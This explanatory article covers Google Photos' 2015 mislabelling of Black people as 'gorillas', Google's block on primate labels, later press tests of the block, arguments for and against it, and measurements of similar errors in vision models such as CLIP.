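# Google Photos and the "gorillas" label: the 2015 error and Google's decision to remove the label

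## The error of June 2015 and Google's response

In June 2015 Google Photos, a photo-storage app launched a month earlier, put pictures of Black people in a folder titled "Gorillas". Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old Black software developer in Brooklyn, found the folder and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Google apologised, tried to correct the error, and within about fifteen hours stopped the app from using the word. This is called a label block, a rule that stops a product from showing or searching a given label, regardless of what the underlying software computes. The block was still in place when journalists tested the app in 2018 and 2023.

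The AI Incident Database entry *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas* lists 23 press reports on the case, and the later ones are mostly about the repair. A brittle fix stops one known failure but does not work for close variants, other products or later systems. People still disagree about whether Google's repair was brittle and whether being brittle was a reason to avoid it.

### How the app sorted pictures

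In *Picture this*, the Google Photos launch post of 28 May, Sabharwal (2015) promised that the app would group users' pictures by people, places and things without manual tagging. Users would then be able to search for pictures of their dog, a daughter's birthday party or the beach.

Google Photos labels pictures with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled example pictures, called training data, to assign labels to new ones. A label is a word such as "dog". Once the classifier attaches it to a photo, the photo appears in the folder of that name and in searches for the word. The classifier learns to recognise a dog without a written description of one. It repeatedly predicts the label of an example, compares its prediction with the correct label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly when it is wrong.

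Google had described such a system two years earlier, when it added photo search to its social network, Google+. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explained that the company used a convolutional neural network, a layered program that turns the pixels of a picture into a long list of numbers. The list can be thought of as the position of a point in a space with a great many dimensions. For each label, the last layer in effect puts a flat dividing plane through that space. Pictures on one side of the plane count as "flower", for example, and a point far over on that side gets a high score for the label. The classifier scores every photo against every label on its list, so a selfie gets a score for "gorilla" just as a picture from the zoo does. The product shows users only the labels whose scores are high enough.

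For the Google+ system the engineers began with about 2,000 labels and trained on 5,000 pictures for each. They launched with only the 1,100 labels that had the best precision, which is the share of photos given a label that actually show the thing named. High precision does not rule out an error like the one in 2015, because it is an average over the pictures the engineers test on. If 99 of every 100 photos labelled "gorilla" show gorillas, precision is 99 per cent, even if every mislabelled photo shows a Black person. And if the test pictures include hardly any Black people, such errors may not affect the figure at all.

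Rosenberg also remarked that the system made mistakes a person might make, such as taking a donkey for a dog or a banana slug for a snake. The 2015 app may have differed in its details, but it also relied on a neural network trained on examples, and such a network confuses images that it represents in similar ways. It does not treat one confusion as worse than another unless engineers design it to.

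### From the tweet to the removal of the label

On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Alciné was half-watching the BET awards and scrolling through his pictures, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had sorted them into folders. CBS News, in *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, listed airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation among the folders in his screenshot, all apparently correct. The remaining folder held pictures of Alciné with a Black female friend. He tweeted the screenshot with an obscenity and the words "My friend's not a gorilla." In further tweets, he wrote that the app did this only with photos of the two of them together, and asked what sample images Google could have collected to get such a result.

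Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google+, answered within an hour and a half, according to The New York Times' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015), or after about two hours, according to CBS News. He called the error "100% Not OK" and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours later he wrote that a fix was on its way.

After the first fix, Alciné reported that two photos still came up when he searched for "gorilla" or "gorillas", according to the tweets collected in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. Zunger passed this to the team and explained that the app should no longer be making folders with that label. He said searches were mostly fixed but could still turn up photos in which the software had failed to detect a face.

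That last remark is a clue to what Google had tried. The company never described its first fix, but a rule such as "do not apply this label where there is a face" would fail in this way, because it would not block the label when the face detector missed a face. If the engineers used such a rule, they relied on a face detector that worked poorly for the people the patch was supposed to protect, since Zunger was also promising better recognition of dark-skinned faces at the time.

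Google then stopped trying to adjust the software and removed the label. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reports one ineffective fix before that decision, while The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports "a couple of unsuccessful attempts". Zunger said on Monday that Google would stop using "Gorillas" as a label and was still clearing up the search results, according to a CNN report carried by The Guardian Nigeria. Alciné confirmed to Mashable, for *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), that the label had gone from his app within 15 hours. The New York Times described the removal of both the label and the ability to search for gorillas as temporary.

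In its public statement Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and conceded that automatic image labelling still needed a lot of work. Zunger's tweets, as quoted in The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), promised two kinds of "longer-term fixes": a list of words to be careful about in photos of people, which would have to vary by language, and better image recognition, for instance on dark-skinned faces. Only better recognition would change what the classifier computes. A word list leaves the classifier's mistakes in place and tries to keep users from seeing the worst of them. Removing a label from the whole product does the same thing less selectively.

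### Where the accounts differ

Reporters have given at least two accounts of how Alciné found the folder. In the WNYC version, he saw a selfie from his friend pop up in the app, then came across the folder while scrolling through his own photos. Forbes' *Google Photos Tags Two African-Americans As Gorillas Through Facial Recognition Software* (2015) also reports that he found the album when he logged on. Metz (2021) tells it differently in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, a New York Times article adapted from his book on the AI industry. In his account, a friend sent Alciné a link to snapshots the friend had posted to Google Photos, and Alciné saw the folder when he clicked on it.

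The image seems more likely to have come from Alciné's own Google account than from a shared link. Zunger asked to examine Alciné's account, and the launch post had promised that the automatic grouping would be private to each user, so it is hard to see how a shared link would have displayed such a folder. Alciné has since confirmed this from memory in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (Alcine, 2025), a newsletter entry from September 2025 that he signs without the accent. His recollection is not exact, since he dates his 2015 post to the last day of June, two days later than the 2015 reports do.

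Accounts differ on who was in the pictures. Most of the 2015 reports say Alciné and a friend, and CBS News calls the photos selfies. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* says "a black couple", though his tweets and the newsletter describe her as a friend, one he knew from high school. Metz describes photos that Alciné had taken of the friend and does not place him in them. The newsletter adds members of Alciné's family, but it probably does not mean that the app labelled them as gorillas too. The screenshot also showed a correctly labelled graduation, which according to WNYC was his brother's, and the newsletter's caption mentions only the friend as someone the app had categorised as a gorilla.

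Metz is the only source for the number of photos. He writes that there were more than 80, all from a concert in Prospect Park nearly a year earlier. The 2015 reports give no total, but they do not contradict him, because Alciné had tweeted that he was cutting the results short for privacy. Pictures of the same person on the same outing resemble one another, so a classifier that mislabels one will tend to mislabel the others, and the 80 wrong labels were not 80 separate failures. Mashable found no other users who had come forward with similar complaints.

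### Why this mistake wounds more than others

Google Photos had also been labelling dogs as horses that spring, but that error drew no demands for an apology. The "gorilla" label was different because Europeans and Americans had for centuries compared Black people to apes to place them below the rest of humanity. Colonial writers ranked the races in a "great chain of being", with white people near the top and Black people at the bottom. The Society Pages (2012) illustrates this idea with a drawing from Charles White's 1799 book on the "regular gradation" of man and animals. People still throw bananas at Black athletes, as The Conversation notes. *Intersectional dehumanization in faces* cites work by Goff and colleagues, who showed that white Americans often link Black people with apes and that this link strongly affects how they act.

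Alciné knew this history and told WNYC that, of all the derogatory terms the app might have used, it had used that one. A user who sees the word on a picture of a friend cannot tell from the screen whether a bigot or a badly trained program put it there, and it is insulting either way. The error also affected Alciné's private life. By his 2025 account, he had to hide his friend's identity for two years, and he moved from New York to California.

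### What went wrong

The most direct evidence on the cause came eight years later, when two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the company had put too few photos of Black people into the training data (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). That would matter because training positions the "gorilla" plane to separate the gorillas in the examples from everything else in the examples. Training does little to keep the plane out of the region where photos of dark-skinned people fall unless the examples include plenty of such photos, taken in all sorts of light.

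The same two people said that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. The make-up of the staff probably made this worse. African Americans were 2 per cent of Google's workforce in 2015, according to USA Today. Testers try a photo app on pictures of their own friends and families, and a random group of 50 Google employees would have had more than a one-in-three chance of including no Black people.

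Zunger's explanation in 2015 focused more on faces and photographic conditions. He tweeted that obscured faces cause trouble in image recognition, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He added that the software used to tag people of all races as dogs. In a tweet that Forbes quoted, he said that until recently it had confused white faces with dogs and seals. He seems to have meant that the fault was general, but his example can also support the former employees. Google had evidently noticed and dealt with the app's confusion of white people with seals, while the error that affected Black people reached a customer's account.

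These explanations are broadly compatible, since thin training data would produce the error, poor handling of dark skin in low contrast would make it more likely, and narrow testing would fail to catch it. Alciné, however, recalls in his newsletter that some public figures, themselves people of colour, defended Google at the time by saying that it had taken care to include "diverse people" in its photo collection. That could be true even if the training data was thin, because a collection can include Black people but too few of them, or too few in the conditions of an ordinary snapshot. Rosenberg had written of the 2013 system that its training pictures came from the web and were far more carefully composed than the photos people take themselves. His team found that the classifier handled the difference, but he did not report how well it did so for different groups of people.

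The photo site Flickr had made a similar mistake in May 2015, when it introduced automatic tags that labelled pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal". According to USA Today, it tagged a white woman as an ape too. Two companies making much the same mistake within two months suggests a weakness in the method engineers then used, more than a slip by one team. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubted that anyone could correct such errors one at a time. He told WNYC that people would have to explain to the machine why particular mistakes were wrong, with thousands or millions of examples, and that a company using the technology had to accept that there would be mistakes.

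People outside Google still do not know how much each cause contributed. In the first days, the company said it was trying to find out exactly how the error had happened, but it appears never to have published a technical account. No one outside the company has the training data, the scores the classifier gave Alciné's photos, or the results of any later test on similar pictures.

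## What tests of the label block found in 2018 and 2023

When Google removed the label in 2015, it said it was working on longer-term fixes. In January 2018, the technology magazine Wired used photos of gorillas to check whether the label had come back, and The New York Times did the same in May 2023. Neither could find a gorilla in Google Photos by searching for one.

A search can return nothing because the company blocked the label, because the classifier never learned it, or because the classifier failed to recognise the particular pictures. So both publications also searched for other animals. If an app finds kangaroos and baboons but no gorillas, a weak classifier is an unlikely explanation.

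### Wired's three tests

Wired first tested Google Photos on a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. According to Đuđić Kalinin, in *There, I fixed it*, the service found most of the animals but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. A classifier that can recognize a marmoset should also be able to recognize a gorilla, so the missing results suggested a deliberate block.

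Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* noted that Wired could find some kinds of monkey as long as it left the word "monkey" out of the search. The classifier evidently still recognised those animals, and the app seems to have withheld results only when the user typed a blocked word.

In its second test, Wired uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas. Some came up in searches for their surroundings, such as "forest" or "zoo", but the rest were hard to find at all. Users could not find the gorilla photos by searching for the animal itself.

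In a third test, Wired uploaded more than 10,000 images from face-recognition research and searched them using words for race. "African American" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. "Black man", "black woman" and "black person" returned black-and-white photographs of people, sorted correctly by gender but not by skin colour. Only "afro" and "African" brought up Black people, according to Trusted Reviews.

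Đuđić Kalinin concluded from these results that Google had also restricted racial categories, while Trusted Reviews thought the software was having trouble finding the right pictures. The black-and-white photographs suggest a simpler explanation, that the app had no label for race and treated "black" as a description of the picture's style. Google may have left such labels out on purpose, but the company's confirmation reported by both outlets covered only words for monkeys and apes.

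The firmest evidence from 2018 is Google's confirmation to Wired. A spokesperson said the company had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was now blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" too, and that image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect". Đuđić Kalinin takes this statement to mean that Google added the other three words later. If so, the block had grown from one label to four before any outsider tested it systematically.

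Google blocked the label in Photos but not in all its other products. Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service that Google sells to developers, could still identify gorillas when Wired tried it. Google Lens, which identifies whatever a user points a phone camera at, seems to have been more restricted, since Gizmodo Australia listed "censoring Lens" among the fixes that deal with public outrage but leave the underlying system unchanged.

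### The New York Times test of 2023

Five years later, The New York Times searched a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, in Google Photos, Apple Photos, Amazon Photos and Microsoft OneDrive.

PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* describes how reporters searched for animals in a collection of photos that included primates. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The only primates it found were lemurs. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or an ape because it judged that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

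Apple Photos likewise found particular animals accurately but not most primates. A search for "gorilla" did return pictures that contained the word itself, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because the app can read printed text as well as recognise objects. This means Apple had not blocked the word from searches, whereas Google seems to have blocked "monkey" in 2018. Apple's app just didn't connect the word "gorilla" with the animal's appearance.

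Apple's gap existed before the New York Times test. In September 2019, an iPhone user with gorilla photos in his collection reported that searching for "gorilla" returned no results, only an offer to search for "Mammal" or "Elephant" (*Suggested searches in Apple Photos*, 2019). The search software evidently associated gorillas with mammals. A month later, another user asked on Apple's support forum why his phone could find cars, doors and cats but not monkeys (*Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, 2019). His monkeys did appear when he searched for "animals", so the classifier had at least recognised them as animals.

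These are two people's experiences, and Apple might never have trained its classifier to recognise monkeys or gorillas, though that would be an odd omission in an app that recognised so many other animals. The Museum of Failure claims in its entry *Google PHOTOS* that Apple copied Google's fix. The dates are consistent with this, but the museum offers no evidence about how Apple decided, and Apple declined to comment on the 2023 findings.

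According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, Microsoft OneDrive found no animals of any kind, and Amazon Photos returned results but applied its labels too broadly. OneDrive's failure to find a gorilla is therefore no sign of a block. The summary's claim that Google and Apple avoid labelling primates "altogether" is too strong, because lemurs were an exception.

The New York Times also tried Google Lens in 2023. When shown a gorilla, Lens brought up pictures of other gorillas as visual matches but did not name the animal. Lens finds matches by comparing the lists of numbers that its neural network makes from pictures, which doesn't require a word for the animal, so it could still match gorillas while the name was withheld.

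### How the block changed between the tests

For Google Photos, the two tests compare as follows.

| | Wired, January 2018 | The New York Times, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 40,000 with many animals; 20 of chimps and gorillas; more than 10,000 of faces | 44 of people, animals and objects |
| Gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon, orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Gibbon, marmoset | Found | No result reported |
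| Lemur | No result reported | Found |
| What Google confirmed | A block on "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" | No labelling of anything as a monkey or ape |

Baboons and orangutans disappeared from search between the two tests, which suggests that Google had widened the block. The test results alone do not prove this, because the two publications used different pictures. A collection of 44 images that also has to cover people and household objects can hold only a few primates of each kind. If it had one baboon and one orangutan, and the app normally finds four animals out of five, the app would miss both by chance about once in 25 tries (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). That is unlikely, but it cannot be ruled out.

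Google's own statements make it much more likely that the block widened between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 the company confirmed that it blocked four words, which did not cover baboons. In 2023 it described a ban on monkeys and apes as a whole, which covers both baboons and orangutans. The ban would not cover lemurs, which are primates but neither monkeys nor apes, and this also fits the test results. Gibbons and marmosets should also have disappeared from searches, though the published results do not mention them. Google has not said when it made the change or whether a new mistake prompted it.

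Neither test could show whether Google had repaired the classifier, because a search for a blocked label returns nothing whether the software has learned to tell Black people from gorillas or still confuses them. If the label had been on, Wired could have searched for "gorilla" among the more than 10,000 pictures of faces it had in the app and counted how many were mislabeled.

### What is known in 2026

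No one appears to have published a test of primate searches in Google Photos since May 2023, so it is unknown whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure says it is, but reports no test. It also says Google blocked "all related tags" along with the main words, which was not true in 2018, when searching for "baboon" still worked.

The 2023 result is also a poor guide to the present because Google has since rebuilt the search. In September 2024 it let selected American users try Ask Photos, which uses Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to answer questions in everyday language, such as where the family camped on its last trip to Yosemite. The same day, Google began upgrading the ordinary search to handle longer descriptions, according to its product manager's announcement, *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024). Nearly half a billion people were using search in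 the app every month at the time.

In June 2025 Aspinall wrote that Ask Photos "isn't where it needs to be" in speed, quality and ease of use, and that Google had paused its rollout, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy*. PetaPixel's *Google Resumes Rollout of AI-Based ‘Ask Photos’ Image Search* (2025) reports that Google resumed the rollout later that month. The relaunched version included the classic search, so that a simple query such as "dogs" would return results immediately while Gemini kept working. In March 2026 the head of Google Photos announced a switch between classic and AI results, according to Tom's Guide's *Google caves, lets people search Google Photos without AI*. By July people who had opted into Ask Photos could use the switch on the results page, according to Mangalam (2026), *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI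 and classic search*. Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, still describes the feature as experimental, and users who do not opt in keep the classic search.

A search for "gorilla" can therefore now go through either of two systems, and a block in one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. In the older system, engineers can block a term by deleting it from a fixed list of labels. A model like Gemini has no such list, because it can describe a picture in any words it has learned. To keep it from identifying gorillas, Google would have to filter the user's question or the model's answer, or train the model to avoid the subject.

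There are a few inconclusive hints about what Google has done. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports that some users complain Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A surviving block would have this effect, but the same users complain that Ask Photos cannot find text in their pictures, so the search may just be poor. When the head of Google Photos listed her favourite improved searches in March, she named turtles, purple dresses and lipstick, according to Thurrott's *Google Photos now lets users disable Ask Photos search experience*.

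In August 2026 a Reddit user reported that Google Photos returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", in Ask Photos or in classic search, while "hemp" brought up the pictures he wanted. In *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), Android Authority suspected Gemini's safety filters, but pointed out that these would not explain why classic search also failed. Wired found a very similar pattern in 2018, when a blocked word returned nothing but a near-synonym returned results. If the Reddit report is right, Google still blocks words in both kinds of search, and it could easily have kept "gorilla" among them.

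## The case for removing the labels

Google spokesman Michael Marconi told The New York Times in 2023 that the company blocked the labels because their benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". He did not explain how Google had weighed the two, or whose harm it had in mind. He did say that Google had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image collections, so by its own account the company had worked on the classifier as well as blocking the labels.

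Margaret Mitchell gave a fuller defence in the same article. She joined Google after the 2015 error, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team. She said she had supported removing the label, "at least for a while", because people rarely need an app to label a gorilla, and a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She was not speaking for Google, which had fired her two years earlier, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.

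Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that a label like this hurts more than one user, because it lowers the standing of a whole social group, including members who never see the photo. They also point out that the word "gorilla" and a picture of Black people are demeaning only when paired, so a company that checks its list of labels for slurs won't catch the problem.

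Removing the "gorilla" label doesn't erase a group of people, because the word doesn't name one. Removing other labels can do that harm. Katzman and colleagues would say that an app erases Jews if it has labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Blocking "gorilla" mainly inconveniences people who want to find their pictures of apes, and they can still scroll or try searching for "zoo".

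Facebook reasoned similarly when it built a tool, launched in 2016, that describes photos to blind users. The project's lead said that in some cases "no data is better than bad data". According to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021), Facebook's engineers started with 200 common concepts and removed 103 that were sensitive, disputed or hard for software to learn. The tool mentioned a remaining concept only when it was at least about 80 per cent confident, or 98 per cent for a few sensitive ones. Facebook's researchers cited the "gorillas" error as a reason for such caution, since a blind user cannot check the description against the picture.

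### Errors at Google's scale

Mitchell's second argument is that billions of people use Google's services, so a fault that affects one user in a billion will still turn up somewhere. She called it "the poisoned needle in a haystack". Google reported 1.5 billion monthly users for Photos in 2025. If each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the error, the chance that at least one would see it would be about 78 per cent (1 − e^−1.5).

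The chance per photo matters more, because people have thousands of photos each. An example shows how it affects the argument. Only the first number is real: Google's *Ask Photos*, an announcement from May 2024, says that users upload over 6 billion photos a day. The rest are assumptions:

- 60,000 of the day's photos show gorillas, and the classifier finds 95 per cent of them, which makes 57,000 correct labels.
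- 3 billion photos show people, and the classifier labels one in a million of these "gorilla", which makes 3,000 wrong labels.
- It never puts the label on anything else, and each wrong label insults one person.

Precision is then 57,000 out of 60,000, or 95 per cent. The app would insult 3,000 people every day, even though that precision would look respectable in an engineer's report. Removing the label would prevent those insults but give up 57,000 correct labels, or 19 for each insult. Removal is therefore right if one insult does more harm than 19 correct labels do good, and hardly anyone would dispute that it does.

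If the classifier improved until it mislabeled only one photo of a person in a billion, and still found as many gorillas, the app would label three people a day as gorillas. Removing the label would then give up 19,000 correct labels for each insulting one it prevented, so it would be less obvious whether to remove it.

| Photos of people labelled "gorilla" | Insults a day | Precision | Correct labels lost per insult prevented |
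|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 300,000 | 16% | 0.19 |
| One in a million | 3,000 | 95% | 19 |
| One in a billion | 3 | 99.995% | 19,000 |

The last column is the break-even ratio, p/(1 − p), where p is the precision. This ratio rises steeply as precision approaches 100 per cent.

A classifier that picks the most probable label does not make this comparison. *What should AI see?* (2022) sets out an alternative rule, which assigns a level of harm to each kind of confusion and picks the label with the lowest expected harm. If a photo shows either a gorilla or a person, and a wrong "gorilla" label does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, showing the label is worthwhile only if the probability of a gorilla is above c/(c + 1). That threshold is 95 per cent for c = 19 and 99.995 per cent for c = 19,000. By the same formula, Facebook's thresholds of 80 and 98 per cent imply that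 a wrong description is 4 or 49 times as bad as a correct one is good, provided the tool's confidence matches how often it is right. Blocking the label amounts to setting c so high that no photo could qualify.

The example probably overstates the label's benefit, because it counts every correct label as useful, and most never help anyone. Google said in 2025 that 370 million people searched their photos each month, about a quarter of all users. PetaPixel's *Google Photos Turns 10, Now Hosts Over 9 Trillion Photos and Videos* (2025) quotes an earlier wording of the same post that gave the figure as 370 million searches, which would make searching rarer still. Few of those searches can have been for gorillas. If users ever look for only one in a hundred of the correctly labelled gorilla photos, the 57,000 useful labels fall to 570, and the break-even ratio at one error in a billion falls from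 19,000 to 190.

This helps the defence only if users see the wrong labels without searching. In 2015 they did, because the app made folders automatically. If the app used the label only to answer searches, most people with a mislabelled photo would never find out, because they would have no reason to search for "gorilla". The discount would then apply to the insults as well, perhaps more heavily, since people who had been to see gorillas would be more likely to search for the word.

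The ratio also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The label helps anyone who photographs gorillas, while the errors that matter most here harm Black people. Suppose one in ten of the photos of people shows a Black person, and all the wrong labels are applied to those photos. An average error rate of one in a million is then one in 100,000 for Black people and zero for everyone else. Someone who objects to insulting one group for the small convenience of another will want a much higher ratio before restoring the label.

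### Practical advantages of a block

Google needed a quick repair, and engineers can block a label without collecting new pictures, retraining the classifier or even knowing what went wrong.

The block also works equally well on every photo because it only compares words. Lighting, skin tone or a half-hidden face can't affect it, as they could Google's first fix, which apparently relied on face detection. As long as engineers apply the block everywhere in the product, it cannot fail for the exact word they block.

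Retraining cannot offer that certainty, and it is hard to prove that a retrained classifier is good enough. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen photos, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To rule out an error rate above one in a million, Google would need to test the classifier on about 3 million photos of people without a mistake. For one in a billion, it would need about 3 billion, as many as users upload in a day in the example. Even with no mistakes, the 10,000 or so face images in Wired's 2018 test could only have shown that the rate was below about one in 3,300.

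The test photos would also have to resemble the pictures people take. Vicente Ordóñez Román, a computer scientist who studies image recognition, said in WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) that it is very hard to anticipate everything a system will encounter once it is in use. Google could avoid this problem by running the classifier on real uploads without showing the results, and checking only the photos it labeled as gorillas. But then employees would have to look at users' private pictures, or ask each user's permission, as Zunger did with Alciné.

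Google's spokesperson also told WIRED that users can report labelling mistakes. That is a reasonable safeguard when the app mistakes a donkey for a dog, but if it labels someone's friend a gorilla, users can report the label only after it has done harm.

### When the block should end

One could object that these arguments support only a temporary block. Mitchell defended it only "for a while", but neither she nor Google has said publicly what would end it.

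Suppose Google decided that one insult was as bad as losing 1,000 correct labels. In the example, the block would be right at one error in a million, where the break-even ratio is 19, but wrong at one in a billion, where the ratio is 19,000. Google should lift the block once the classifier made fewer than 57 such errors a day, or about one for every 53 million photos of people. A block that was right in 2015 can therefore become wrong as the classifier improves, even if nobody changes their mind about how bad the insult is. Google would have to choose a ratio and measure the error rate to know whether this has happened, and it has published neither.

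Research on other image models shows that the rate of such errors can change a great deal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP model, reports a test in which CLIP put 4.9 per cent of face images, and about 14 per cent of those of Black people, into the classes "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" or "orangutan". Young people were especially likely to be put in these classes, and adding "child" to the possible labels sharply reduced those errors. Training also affects the rate. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), a model trained in the standard way on labelled pictures gave people non-human labels more often than models that had first learned from uncurated pictures without labels.

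A newer or generally better model does not necessarily make fewer of these errors. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, had several models match cropped faces to about 1,000 everyday labels. They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five guesses were apes, monkeys, pigs or cockroaches. BLIP-2, which beat CLIP on standard tests, gave harmful results for 44.5 per cent of the people with the darkest skin and 6.7 per cent of those with the lightest. The ratio between those two rates was more than twice CLIP's.

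These percentages are far higher than any photo app would produce, because the models had to rank the labels even when their confidence scores were low, whereas an app can show no label. BLIP-2 gave its harmful guesses low scores, so a confidence threshold would have removed many of them. Larger versions of CLIP gave their harmful guesses higher scores than smaller versions did. Google therefore can't assume that eight or eleven years of general progress have solved the problem, though its critics have to allow that the error rate may have changed since 2015.

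Ordóñez Román speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people but not want to risk their reputations on it. If he is right, Google is partly protecting itself. A company can consider its own reputation when it decides what to sell, but that is a much weaker reason than Mitchell's concern for the people the mistake demeans.

A defender of a permanent block could reply that the harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of errors. "It only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications," Mitchell said. Millions of people may see a single screenshot, so cutting the errors from 3,000 a day to three might prevent little of the damage. Even at one error in a billion, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one wrong label on any day in the example. Google would need a rate of about one in 11 trillion to expect only one error in ten years,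 and no test could realistically confirm a rate that low.

This position is coherent, but it does not allow for Mitchell's "for a while". Google has also not followed it consistently, since its Cloud Vision service could still identify gorillas in 2018.

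## The case against leaving the labels off

Removing the "gorilla" label changed what users saw but not the classifier, so if the app confused Black people with gorillas before the change, it still did afterward. In 2023 Vicente Ordóñez Román asked The New York Times, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Image-recognition software also helps steer cars and helps police find suspects, where a mistake can do harm even if no one sees a label.

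Jacky Alciné told the same newspaper, "I'm going to forever have no faith in this A.I." Two years later, he explained part of his reasoning in his newsletter, arguing that a company can collect enough varied photos to satisfy its own checks and still repeat assumptions it has inherited. His example is photographic film, which manufacturers designed around white skin and, by his account, corrected for darker tones only when the chocolate industry needed them to. A product can evidently pass its maker's tests for decades if the tests overlook the same things as the design.

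The block also prevented the public from seeing whether the classifier had improved. Any user could discover the error in June 2015 by opening the app, but no user has been able to since. The New York Times wrote that Google worked on the technology but "never allowed users to judge those efforts". Google also has less reason to finish fixing the classifier when users can't see the result.

### Errors outside the block

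If the weakness remained, it should have appeared in products where Google had not blocked the word. One was Google's Nest home-security camera, which uses AI to tell whether a visitor is familiar. Years after the Photos error, the camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google rushed to fix the problem before customers had access.

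This account comes from one anonymous person, who did not say how often the camera made the mistake or how Google corrected it. It supports the critics, because blocking a word in Photos did not stop Google from building another product with much the same fault. But it suggests that Google's testing had improved, since this time employees caught the error before release.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, found a similar problem in software already on sale. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes how a lawyer's iPhone had put pictures of Black people under "Animal". AlgorithmWatch ran the lawyer's example and a slightly altered version through Google's labelling service for developers, which added "Mammal" only to the one with darker-skinned cartoon characters. The service usually labelled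 other cartoon characters as animals too when a dark overlay was added to their skin.

Changing only the skin tone is a good way to isolate its effect. But the images were drawings, AlgorithmWatch did not report how many it tried, and a white colleague's children had also appeared under "Animal" on an iPhone. Google called its own result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating.

The AlgorithmWatch result also shows a limit of blocking words. Labeling a person "animal" or "mammal" is insulting in much the same way as "gorilla", but a list of blocked ape names doesn't cover those words. Google could block them too, but photo search would be much worse if it couldn't find animals.

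Other companies chose different remedies. When Flickr's automatic tags labelled Black people "ape" in May 2015, the company said its software would learn from users deleting wrong tags, which left the people it had insulted to correct its mistakes. In September 2021 Facebook showed viewers of a newspaper video featuring Black men a prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". It apologised and switched off the whole recommendation feature. The error happened even though Facebook's own researchers had already cited the "gorillas" error as a reason for caution in another of its products.

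### Measurements on later models

Nobody outside Google can measure the Photos classifier, but researchers have measured the same error in other models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP, contains the best-known figures. CLIP turns a picture and a set of candidate phrases into lists of numbers, then picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's, so anyone can add a label by typing it.

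OpenAI's researchers took 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by age, gender and race. They gave CLIP 14 labels, one for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. Then they added four non-human labels, three of which were apes, and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

| Group in FairFace | Given a non-human label | Given a crime label |
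|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label 2.6 times as often as it did white faces, but it gave a crime label to white faces more often than to Black faces.

These rates depend heavily on which labels the tester offers, as adding "child" showed. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) make this their main warning in *Evaluating CLIP*, a shorter account of the same tests.

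A later repetition of the test suggests that the error can almost disappear. *DataComp* (2023), which trained new CLIP models on pictures from the web, found that they gave non-human labels to at most 0.1 per cent of faces in any group, although crime labels remained common. The low rate may be partly because the project's software blurs the faces in its training pictures. The result is the best evidence against the critics' suspicion that the problem is permanent. But 0.1 per cent is one face in a thousand, and a photo app with billions of pictures would need a rate thousands of times lower.

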